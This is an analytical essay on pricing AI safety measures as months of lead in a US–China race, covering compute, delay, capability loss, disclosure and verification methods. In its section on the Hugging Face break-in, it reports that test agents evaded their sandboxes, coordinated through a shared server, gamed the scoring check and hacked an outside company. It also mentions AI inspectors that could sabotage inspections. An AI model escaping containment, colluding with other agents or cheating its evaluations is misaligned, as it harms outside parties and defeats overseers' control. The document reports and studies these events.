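According to Gan, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) work out how much safety states choose under different information about capabilities, and ask how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. A race is decisive if a small advantage settles who wins, as in the example above, where finishing a day earlier is enough. If luck also played a part, a leader three months ahead would lose less by spending a fourth month on safety, so publishing the lead would probably do less damage.

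An estimator should be more wary of publishing capability scores when two states are nearly level. Anyone can already test most released models, so the scores mainly add information about unreleased ones.

### Ways to reveal less

A state can often satisfy inspectors while showing them less, but it then has to pay in time, computing power or flexibility.

**Redacted reports** mainly cause delay. The companies in METR's study could remove whatever they liked before publication, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations. In a related exercise, only one employee knew the findings and had to keep them from their manager for three weeks. These restrictions need not delay a model's release, but they do delay any response to what the evaluators found. The AI Futures Project suggests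 letting auditors with full access decide case by case what a company may leave out of its published safety research. This stops the company from hiding whatever it likes, but it gives the auditors a lot of sensitive information that could leak.

**Trusted execution environments** are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. An inspector could test a model this way without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced national intelligence agency. The AI Futures Project considers the method strong enough for rules within one country, where a company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to cheat. It wants stronger hardware for agreements between states.

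A **zero-knowledge proof** shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use one to prove that it trained a model with the declared amount of computing, without publishing its code. Producing a proof generally takes far more computing than the work it covers, so a state would probably prove only a sample of the training steps. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the step it covered, proving one step in 10,000 would add 10% to the total computing.

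Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the work inside a trusted data centre. Suppose a laboratory divides a training run into 1,000 parts and falsifies ten of them. If inspectors repeat 100 parts chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false part. This check adds 10% to the computing needed for the run. Repeating 200 parts raises the chance to about 89%.

**AI inspectors** could read everything, and the AI Futures Project notes that people can easily shut them down and wipe their memory afterwards. Scher describes a version that would read a laboratory's code, records and research documents and report only findings about compliance. This is close to the perfect third party in Coe and Vaynman's theory, which sees everything and reveals only whether a state has complied.

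However, both states would have to trust the same AI system. They would need to know that it ran every time it should have, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not itself sabotaging the inspection. Even short answers can reveal a lot. One yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the possibilities on average, but 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million. An agreement should therefore limit the number of questions and fix their wording in advance. The compute required is the inference needed to read all the material, and it grows with the amount of research the laboratory does.

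**Limits on connections between chips** can be inspected with access to the hardware but not the software. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions, but they cannot efficiently join a large training run. The state gives up the freedom to move those chips from inference to training, which could be a serious loss if it later needs to restart development quickly.

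Equipment for such checks may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that Plan A would require several billion dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Time will probably be the greater difficulty. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

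They also point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A state that wants an agreement next year may therefore have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, while one that starts building the equipment now could later give them much less access.

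## Converting the costs into months of lead

An official may have to choose between a safety measure that uses 3% of the country's chips and one that delays its next model by two weeks. Comparing them requires a common unit, and in a race the natural one is months of lead. A delay is already measured in time. If a safety measure sets the leader's whole programme back by a month, the raw lead and the catch-up time both shrink by about a month. Compute, capability and disclosure have to be converted into months, at rates that people know only roughly and that change with the speed of AI progress.

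### From computing power to time

Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. Applying this to small changes requires the assumption that equal ratios are worth equal time, so that going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 gains as many months as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If a tenfold advantage is worth D months and a safety measure raises the cost of training by a fraction r, then

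months lost = D × log₁₀(1 + r)

Safety rules that add 2% to training costs, the top of Alexander's range, shorten the lead by 0.10 to 0.21 months, or about 3 to 6 days. In reverse, the formula equates a six-week wait (1.4 months) with a 14% rise in training costs if D is 24, or a 30% rise if D is 12. At these rates, a test that delays the next training run by six weeks shortens the lead far more than one that uses 2% of the chips.

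Six weeks is also a large part of the national lead if every American company has to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week wait would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

Alexander gives no derivation for the one to two years, but other data offer a check. The frontier advances because training runs get bigger and because better methods get more out of the same chips. A tenfold advantage in computing is worth the time that these two trends together take to multiply effective computing power by ten. If methods improve by a factor of a each year and training runs grow by a factor of g, then

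D = 12 ÷ log₁₀(a × g)

Effective computing power grows tenfold a year if D is 12 months and about threefold a year if D is 24 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. It estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, with about 0.30 coming from better methods. The other 0.25 implies that training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Effective computing power therefore grew 27-fold a year, which makes D 8.4 months.

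| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Value of a tenfold advantage (D) | Cost of a 2% rise in training costs | Rise in training costs equal to a six-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 24 months | 6 days | 14% |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3 days | 30% |
| 27-fold | 8.4 months | 2 days | 46% |

When AI advances faster, a given number of chips is equivalent to fewer months of lead, so it takes more chips to make up for a delay of the same length.

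Ho and colleagues' figure is uncertain too. They estimated how much extra computing helps from three families of Meta's Llama models, which give values of D from 6 to 10 months. An analyst could reasonably start with 12 months and check whether the decision changes at 8 or 24.

The rate may also have changed a lot this year. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If capability had sped up as much, Alexander's 12 to 24 months would shrink to 1.7 to 3.4 months, and making up for a six-week wait would take 2.5 to 6.4 times the computing power.

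Capability has not sped up that much, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on a broad capability index, while o3 scored 149. An estimator should therefore base D on the capability of finished models.

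### Which chips to count

Alexander's rate compares the size of training runs, but a developer can reach the frontier without an especially large one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As 机器之心 explains, developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data.

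The percentage in the formula should therefore be a share of all research computing. If a final training run uses a tenth of a laboratory's research computing, tests that need 2% as much computing as the run use 0.2% of the total and delay the laboratory by hours instead of days.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models research computing directly. As in Gan's model of customers' chips, the period from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months if half of all chips do capability research. The speed of research rises with the square root of the chips it uses, and the total number of chips doubles every six months. If x% of chips do research throughout, the period ends after T months, where

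2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

With 25% of chips in research, the right side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing. The formula also gives the earlier figure of a 0.11-month delay for taking one percentage point of all chips, or 2% of the research chips, out of research.

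| Chips doing research | Cut in research computing | Delay at Alexander's rate | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 49% | 2% | 3–6 days | 3 days |
| From 50% to 25% | 50% | 3.6–7.2 months | 4.1 months |
| From 50% to 5% | 90% | 12–24 months | 15.1 months |

The two methods agree well, even for very large cuts. This is mildly reassuring but doesn't confirm either method, because Gan chose the square root and the growth in chips as illustrative assumptions. If chips doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI reports for the world's new AI capacity, halving the research share would shorten the lead by 4.9 months instead of 4.1.

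The square root has some outside support. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Replacing the square root in Gan's formula with an exponent of 0.45 shortens the four-month delay by only about a week. Tadepalli's version has a separate exponent for labour, so it also gives a rate for staff. Moving a tenth of a laboratory's research labour to safety work slows its progress by 5.6%, compared with 4.6% for a tenth of its research chips. Labour here includes work that AI does, so moving a tenth of the human researchers may slow progress by less than 5.6%.

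These formulas are smooth curves, so they are inaccurate when a cut leaves too few chips for an essential experiment. A laboratory with 10,000 free chips may be able to test an idea that needs 8,000 at once. If a safety measure takes 3,000 chips, only 7,000 remain, and the laboratory has to wait for more or drop the idea.

### From lost capability to computing power

Leike's rule in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* prices lost performance by the extra inference needed to regain it. If a share p of tasks needs n answers each, from which someone picks the best,

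extra inference = p × (n − 1)

This counts only the additional answers, so four answers for one task in ten cost 30% more, not Leike's 40%.

The number of answers a model needs is harder to work out. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, SafeChain training cut one model's success rate on competition mathematics from 40% to 30%. To match its earlier score, the safer model has to solve ten more of every 100 problems. If it retries the problems it failed and 30% of retries succeed, it needs about 33 more attempts, or 33% more inference. But those problems are probably harder, and if only 10% of retries succeed, it needs 100% more inference.

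This works only if someone can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A program can check code or a mathematical proof, but it can't determine which of two assessments of a foreign leader's intentions is right. If an analyst has to compare the answers, the state also uses the analyst's time.

An estimator can then convert extra inference into months. In Gan's model, customers start with 45% of the laboratory's chips. If all their work needs 33% more inference and the laboratory maintains its service by taking chips from research, it has to move about 15% of all its chips, which delays the end of the period by two months. If only a tenth of the work is hard enough to need the extra inference, the delay is about five days. An estimator who applies a loss on the hardest tasks to all of a state's work will therefore overstate the delay many times over.

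Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes older methods of using extra computing at run time from newer ones. The older methods improve a model's answers only up to the most computing it used on any one task in training, while the newer ones keep working beyond that point. If a model relies on the older methods and already runs at its limit, more computing will not recover what safety training took away. Where extra computing does help, it delays the reply if the model uses it for a longer chain of reasoning, but not if the model writes several answers in parallel.

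A drop in a model's overall score can be converted into time. Anthropic scores models on its own version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August. At that rate of about 2.4 points a month, a safety measure that lowers a model's score by two points sets it back nearly four weeks.

The same method can estimate how much lead a state would lose by changing supplier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4. A ministry that replaced Claude with Astra would fall back five to six weeks in general capability. The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. But the score is an average, so the loss could be much larger on the kind of task the ministry needs most.

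Adding chips does not lift a contractual ban on a use, and it usually does not change a model's refusal on principle. The estimator can still ask when the state could do the task some other way. If the best system allowed to do it performs as well as the forbidden one did five months ago, the ban sets the state back five months on that task. If no other system can do it, the loss can't be expressed in months, and the estimator should list it separately, because entering it as a small percentage of all tasks would hide it.

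### From disclosure to time

A rival may learn more every month, as when a state starts to publish its research, or it may gain a lot at once, as when a spy steals a set of training methods. Gan's catch-up formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* covers both cases.

Gan shows that a small, lasting percentage rise in diffusion shortens the catch-up time by the same percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, the difference is six months, so a 10% rise shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months, or a little over two weeks.

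The rule is less reliable for large changes. Halving diffusion would add 4.3 months to the catch-up time under the simple formula, but only 2.9 months under Gan's fuller model, in which the trailing state's own research speeds up as it catches up.

A single leak narrows the gap without changing the rate of diffusion. In the same example, diffusion starts out 3.92 times as fast as the trailing state's own research. If a leak closes a quarter of the gap, that ratio falls to 2.94, and the catch-up time becomes ln(3.94) ÷ 0.133, or about 10.3 months. If the leak closes half the gap, it is 8.2 months. Closing a quarter of the gap saves less than a quarter of the catch-up time because the trailing state would have covered that part quickly anyway, while it still had plenty to copy.

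The leak that closes a quarter of the gap shortens the lead by 1.7 months. A complete halt of about seven weeks by every American laboratory would have the same effect.

To use this, the estimator has to judge how much of the gap a leak would close. If methods improve sixfold a year, six months of secret methods are equivalent to √6, or about 2.4, times the computing power. With Ho and colleagues' D of 8.4 months, that comes to 8.4 × log₁₀(2.4), or a little over three months. A complete leak would then close about half of a six-month lead, and the rest would remain because the leader also has bigger training runs.

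The value of D has to be consistent with the sixfold rate. If methods improve sixfold a year, D can be at most about 15 months, even if training runs stop growing. A D of 24 months would make the same leak worth nine months, which is impossible because the secrets took only six months to discover and the leader's stock of chips was also growing in that time.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so six months of progress in methods could be worth anything from no extra computing power to seven times as much. Kaplan's account makes the bottom of that range hard to believe, at least for Anthropic, and suggests that trade secrets now matter more, relative to the size of a training run, than they used to.

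The value of a leak also depends on what it contains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes 3.7 times. If secret progress divides between data and recipes in the same proportions, a leak of six months of secret recipes without the data would be worth only as much as having about 1.4 times the computing power, and would close about a fifth of a six-month lead. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model uses, so the proportions could be quite different for leading models.

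A rival with few chips may also gain less from a stolen method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed that a method helps equally at every size. If Davidson is right, the figure of 2.4 overstates what a chip-poor rival would gain today, although the secret could become more valuable once the rival has more chips.

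Information about a data centre's location or a government's plans can help a rival attack or decide when to act. It does not improve the rival's models, so catch-up time cannot measure the harm from disclosing it.

### Buying time with computing power

A state can also use chips to shorten a delay. A recent example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

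The two jobs are not equivalent, so dividing one figure by the other would give a meaningless rate. One of the new proofs shows only that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. But the case shows that AI can now do a kind of safety work that used to depend on scarce experts. The work is also easy to divide, since several agents can write proofs for different libraries at the same time.

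When work divides perfectly, ten times as many chips finish it in a tenth of the time and use no more chip-hours in total. The state only needs to have the chips free at the same moment. Steps that must wait for one another set the limit. If those steps take s weeks, and the rest would take w weeks on the chips already assigned, then with n times as many chips

total time = s + w/n

Suppose a safety review takes 12 weeks, and AI agents could divide eight weeks of that work among themselves. Ten times as many chips would cut the review to 4.8 weeks. A hundred times as many would cut it to 4.1, so the second tenfold increase saves only five days.

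If D is between 8.4 and 24 months, making up for a week's delay takes a 2–7% rise in research computing. A safety team that can save a week on the critical path by using less than 2% of research computing should therefore do so, whichever value of D in that range is right. It should not use any extra computing to speed up work that is off the critical path.

AI may take over some of the slow work in a review, which extra chips could then speed up. In the InstructGPT project, people did most of the reading and writing, and a laboratory could now give some of that work to other models. The order and length of other steps are harder to change. Testers cannot evaluate a model before its training ends, engineers cannot repair a fault before the tests find it, and a trial meant to show how a system behaves over a month of use takes a month. Extra chips will save very little time in a review made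 up mostly of such steps.

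## Subtracting what a safety measure gives back

The conversions above give a safety measure's gross cost, or everything the state gives up for it. The state may recover some of that, for example because people prefer the safer model or because the measure prevents an accident. It should base its decision on the net cost, which is the gross cost minus what it recovers.

The subtraction is easy to abuse. The gross cost is usually immediate and fairly certain, while anyone can imagine a large return at some later date. An estimator should therefore count a return only in proportion to the chance that the measure produces it:

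net cost = gross cost − p × R

Here R is the size of the return in months of lead, and p is how much the measure raises the chance of getting it, compared with the baseline. Often nobody knows p, but the estimator can divide the gross cost by R to find the value of p at which the measure breaks even. Suppose a measure uses up two weeks of lead and would save ten by preventing a particular accident. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of the accident by 20 percentage points. If the evidence supports only five points, the saving is half a week. Without evidence, the estimator should enter zero and list the hoped-for saving separately.

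### A more useful model

InstructGPT is the best-known safety work whose benefits seemed to make up for the resources it used. People preferred its smallest version to the raw model, GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when both models had 175 billion parameters, people chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the model should have relied only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The computing a model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its parameters, so a company whose customers were happy with the small model could serve them with less than 1% of the chips the large one would need.

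*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, uses "negative alignment tax" to describe safety work that makes a system more capable. Its main evidence is that every leading laboratory has adopted safety training of this kind, including some that seem to care little about safety. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that such training made models under about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable but improved larger ones.

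Most of this return disappears when the baseline is what the company would have done anyway. An estimator who excludes most of InstructGPT's nine months from the cost because OpenAI would have spent them anyway must also exclude customers' satisfaction from the returns. That leaves only the part of the training that served safety alone. One reader of the essay doubted that this part had a negative cost, reasoning that the model would probably have been at least as capable if OpenAI had told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. Another pointed out that a laboratory may know a more efficient way to gain the same capability. If safety training improves a model by three points and the same chips would otherwise have improved it by five, the net cost is two points.

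People's preferences are also weak evidence of safety. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. A third reader noted that even if safety research made AI more useful on average, a safe version of a very powerful system could remain harder to build than a dangerous one. In that case, a state in a race would still be tempted to build the dangerous one.

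### A model that people will use

A state gains little from a system that its commanders or agencies don't trust enough to use, so even an official who cares only about winning has a reason to fund safety work. Suppose a ministry has 100 possible uses for a model and would approve the raw version for 40 of them. A safer version does every task 5% less well. If all the uses are equally valuable, the ministry gains overall if it approves the safer version for at least three more.

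This return matters most if the rival is better at applying AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and building them into factories, robots and drones sooner. A better American model might not be enough to beat this strategy if it only answers questions in a data centre.

Two decisions by OpenAI provide some evidence that distrust can hold back a finished or planned system. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also says that in August the company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. But an army in a hurry may accept a system that a company would not sell.

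Safety measures can also reduce trust, as Anthropic's limits on Claude did at the Pentagon, and paperwork can discourage use. Alexander objects to a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates, because some may stop using AI altogether. An estimator should ask the officials who approve systems what evidence would change their minds, and count only the uses they name.

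### Weights that a rival cannot steal

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished system without training it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company builds one. Slowing development while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

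In one invented example, the leader is six months ahead, and a theft would cut its lead to one month.

| Choice | Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, weak security | 6 months | 60% | 3.0 months |
| Delay of 1.5 months, better security | 4.5 months | 20% | 3.8 months |
| Full speed, better security | 6 months | 20% | 5.0 months |

The delay is a net gain for the leader here, but only because the chance of theft was already high. If that chance had been below 30%, waiting would have left the leader worse off, even if it had prevented all theft.

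The last row is a problem for this argument because the gain comes from the security, and a state that could get the security without the delay should do so. But strong security seems to take time. OpenAI says meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its next model.

The AI Futures Project also argues that slower progress at the American frontier leaves Chinese companies less to copy. That is true, but the estimate that China would need a year to catch up already includes this effect, so subtracting the benefit from that figure would count it twice.

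### The break-in at Hugging Face

Leaving out a safety measure can cause harm months later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. But the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They left notes for one another on it, then exploited flaws in it to get online.

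*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. Their main aim was to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most already had the right answer but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it too. While looking for a way round this check, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

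OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue. The company took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded it, and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had found another way out, so a short pause without better monitoring achieved little. The technical report concludes that the guardrails OpenAI already used on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to pay to run those guardrails on research as well.

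OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, fifteen states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The European Commission may open a formal investigation this month or next (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes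 loom*, 2026).

It would be wrong to add all this up and call it the saving from prevention.

| What followed | Would prevention have saved it? |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Partly. OpenAI also slowed down because its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| Monitoring that adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers | Mostly not. Prevention would have needed similar monitoring |
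| Penalties in California | Yes for OpenAI, but the money would stay in the United States |
| A European fine of up to 3% of yearly sales | Yes, if it comes. The law exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers these tests |

The penalties are also hard to predict. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the country than either sum, because it could delay later models.

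For the United States, one company's two-week pause is a small loss. Suppose an incident like this shortens the country's lead by a week, and a measure that might prevent it shortens the lead by three days. To break even, the measure has to lower the chance of an incident by 43 percentage points. From a racing state's point of view, incidents of this size will therefore rarely justify much safety work, and the case for that work has to rest mainly on preventing larger incidents.

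The break-in may have prevented something worse. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and tightened its safeguards afterwards. But the company could have learned much the same lesson from what its staff saw in May, before anyone outside it was harmed.

The incident also shows how training for usefulness can make a model more dangerous. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then rewarded it. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Customers value that persistence, but it made these agents harder to contain. An estimator who subtracts a return for usefulness should check whether the same training made an accident more likely.

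### Returns that come late or go to everyone

A state that expects the race to end soon will give little weight to later benefits. If it thinks the race has a 5% chance of ending each month, a benefit that arrives in a year is worth 54% of its full value. A state that is certain the race will end within six months will ignore that benefit, but it still has to bear most safety costs now.

Some benefits of a safety measure also go to the rival. Suppose a serious AI accident anywhere would make both countries stop for six months. If one country prevents that accident with a precaution that takes three days, both avoid the halt, but that country's lead shrinks by three days. The precaution may still be a very good decision, so the estimator should report shared benefits, which don't show up in the lead, beside the net cost. An agreement that both countries take the same precaution would remove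 most of the disadvantage.

If the accident would stop only the country where it happened, the whole six months count towards the lead.

### Whether there is a net cost at all

Alexander argues that the safety rules American legislators have recently considered would cost so little that it is too early to say whether they would slow the United States down or speed it up relative to China. They might speed it up in four ways.

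Safety rules might improve security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Reporting alone doesn't prevent theft, so the security benefit depends on how much the requirement leads companies to strengthen their protections.

American caution might also help the people in China who want more AI safety. Nobody has measured this effect, so it should count as zero until someone does.

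Small rules now might prevent much harsher ones after a disaster, when governments tend to overreact. At Alexander's rates, rules that add 1% to training costs shorten the lead by about two to three days. Suppose a disaster would lead Washington to halt American AI for six months, and the rules would halve the chance of such a disaster, as Alexander supposes they might. On average, the rules would then save more time than they lose if the chance without them was above roughly 1.7–3.5%. Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether it is, so Alexander's uncertainty about whether the rules would shorten or lengthen the lead overall seems right here.

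The argument fails for expensive measures. If rules added 20% to training costs, the chance of a disaster would have to start at 32–63% for the same saving to cover the cost. For a six-week wait by every American company, it would have to start at 46%. Alexander accepts that rules might one day be strict enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage and the United States will have less room to spare. The argument would also fail for cheap rules if they improved neither security nor the chance of avoiding a disaster, because nothing would then offset even a small cost.

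Alexander's remaining reason could mean that safety rules strengthen America's position against China overall. Safety advocates want chips to carry tags that reveal their location, which would also expose smuggling. The projections Alexander cites for 2026 imply that smuggled chips will make up about two thirds of the computing power China adds that year. If tags stopped a tenth of the smuggling, China would add about 7% less computing power, while the whole package of rules would raise American training costs by at most 2%.

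## Deciding which cost weighs most for a given state

The four costs can all be converted into months of lead, but which one a state should worry about most depends on its situation. A six-week delay can lose one race and hardly matter in another. An official can usually find the heaviest cost by asking three questions in order: what decides the race, what the state is short of, and how close the rival is. What decides the race comes first because the answer can make a cost almost irrelevant. For example, if the cheapest system wins, finishing a month late does little harm, however close the rival is.

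### What decides the race

A state may win by being first, by having the best system or by having the cheapest. Kokotajlo sketches a future for each kind of race but doesn't claim that any of them is the most likely.

In the FOOM scenario, one AI system reaches a level where it improves very rapidly and becomes much cheaper to run, giving its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build than its rival's, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. If a tenfold advantage in computing is worth a 12-month lead, the slower project would have needed nearly 90% more research computing to make up the 100 days.

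In Gradual Economic Takeover, AI systems come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The AI designs with the best mix of price and performance spread furthest, and timing hardly matters. Final Conflict has the same slow growth, but powerful factions spend almost a decade struggling for control through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. The cleverest strategy wins, so leaders need the most capable AI advisers and care much less about their price.

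| Scenario | What decides it | Heaviest safety cost | Lightest safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOOM | Arriving first | Calendar cost | Capability cost, once the system is good enough to take off |
| Gradual Economic Takeover | Price and performance | Compute cost of every task, and capability cost | Calendar cost |
| Final Conflict | Performance | Capability cost | Compute cost |

A monitor that adds 20% to inference compute and causes no delay barely hurts a state in the FOOM race, but could lose it a large share of the market in the gradual one. An eight-week test before release matters little in the gradual race but could put the state far behind in the FOOM race.

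The same safety method can also be practical in one race and useless in another. Kokotajlo considers training AI systems to avoid having a big impact on the world. An adviser trained that way would be little use to a national leader in the Final Conflict, who needs advice that changes things, but it could do well in an ordinary economy. Another method trains AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up. Kokotajlo expects this to be fairly quick but expensive. A state could bear the expense in the FOOM race, because the first project to get close would probably attract all the money it needed. Kokotajlo made these judgments in 2020 and calls them "hot takes", but the reasoning doesn't depend on the particular methods.

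Most races could unfold in more than one way, and an unlikely scenario can still determine which cost weighs most. Suppose an official puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 10% and thinks the rival is less than 100 days behind. A 100-day delay would let the rival move ahead, so it carries a 10% chance of losing everything. That could outweigh a moderate loss of sales in the other 90% of cases. This may be why people who doubt a sudden takeoff will happen still treat delay as the most serious cost.

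Officials should also specify what a state would gain by winning the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a state needs to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination. Whether being overtaken matters can depend on the answers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works through a case in which a trailing state secretly continues its research during a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader's frozen system. The leader has far more computing power for research, so after the pause it is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. The leader loses the race by pausing only if the trailing state can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

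### What the state is short of

A safety measure harms a state most when it uses up something the state can't easily replace. The United States has plenty of chips but not much time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's and the American research lead at only a few months.

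China has the opposite problem, and the way its companies compete makes its chip shortage worse. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that describes recent Chinese models as close to the American frontier, free to download and much cheaper to run. A safety measure that makes every answer more expensive would erode that price advantage and take chips that China needs for research.

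The two states also have different secrets to protect from inspectors. American laboratories keep their best models' weights and methods secret, while several leading Chinese companies already publish their weights and so have fewer technical secrets to protect. But a count of China's chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and Beijing may want to hide that count more than any training method.

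Sometimes a state's shortage is outside AI development. A state that lacks the electricity or factories to use a better model loses little if the model arrives two months late, so its officials can worry less about the time testing takes.

### How close the rival is

Two rivals that are equally far behind can pose very different threats. Gan compares states that all trail the leader by six months but differ in how much they rely on copying it and how much on their own research.

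| Share of the trailing state's progress that comes from copying | Its own research speed, compared with the leader's | Months to catch up if the leader halts | Months to catch up if it breaks a mutual pause after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 100% (as many chips as the leader) | 4.4 | 2.4 |

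The trailing states in the top four rows all start six months behind and keep pace with the leader, so an observer who only tested their models couldn't tell them apart. But once the leader stops, one takes twice as long as another to catch up, because a state can continue its own research after it runs out of the leader's advances to copy.

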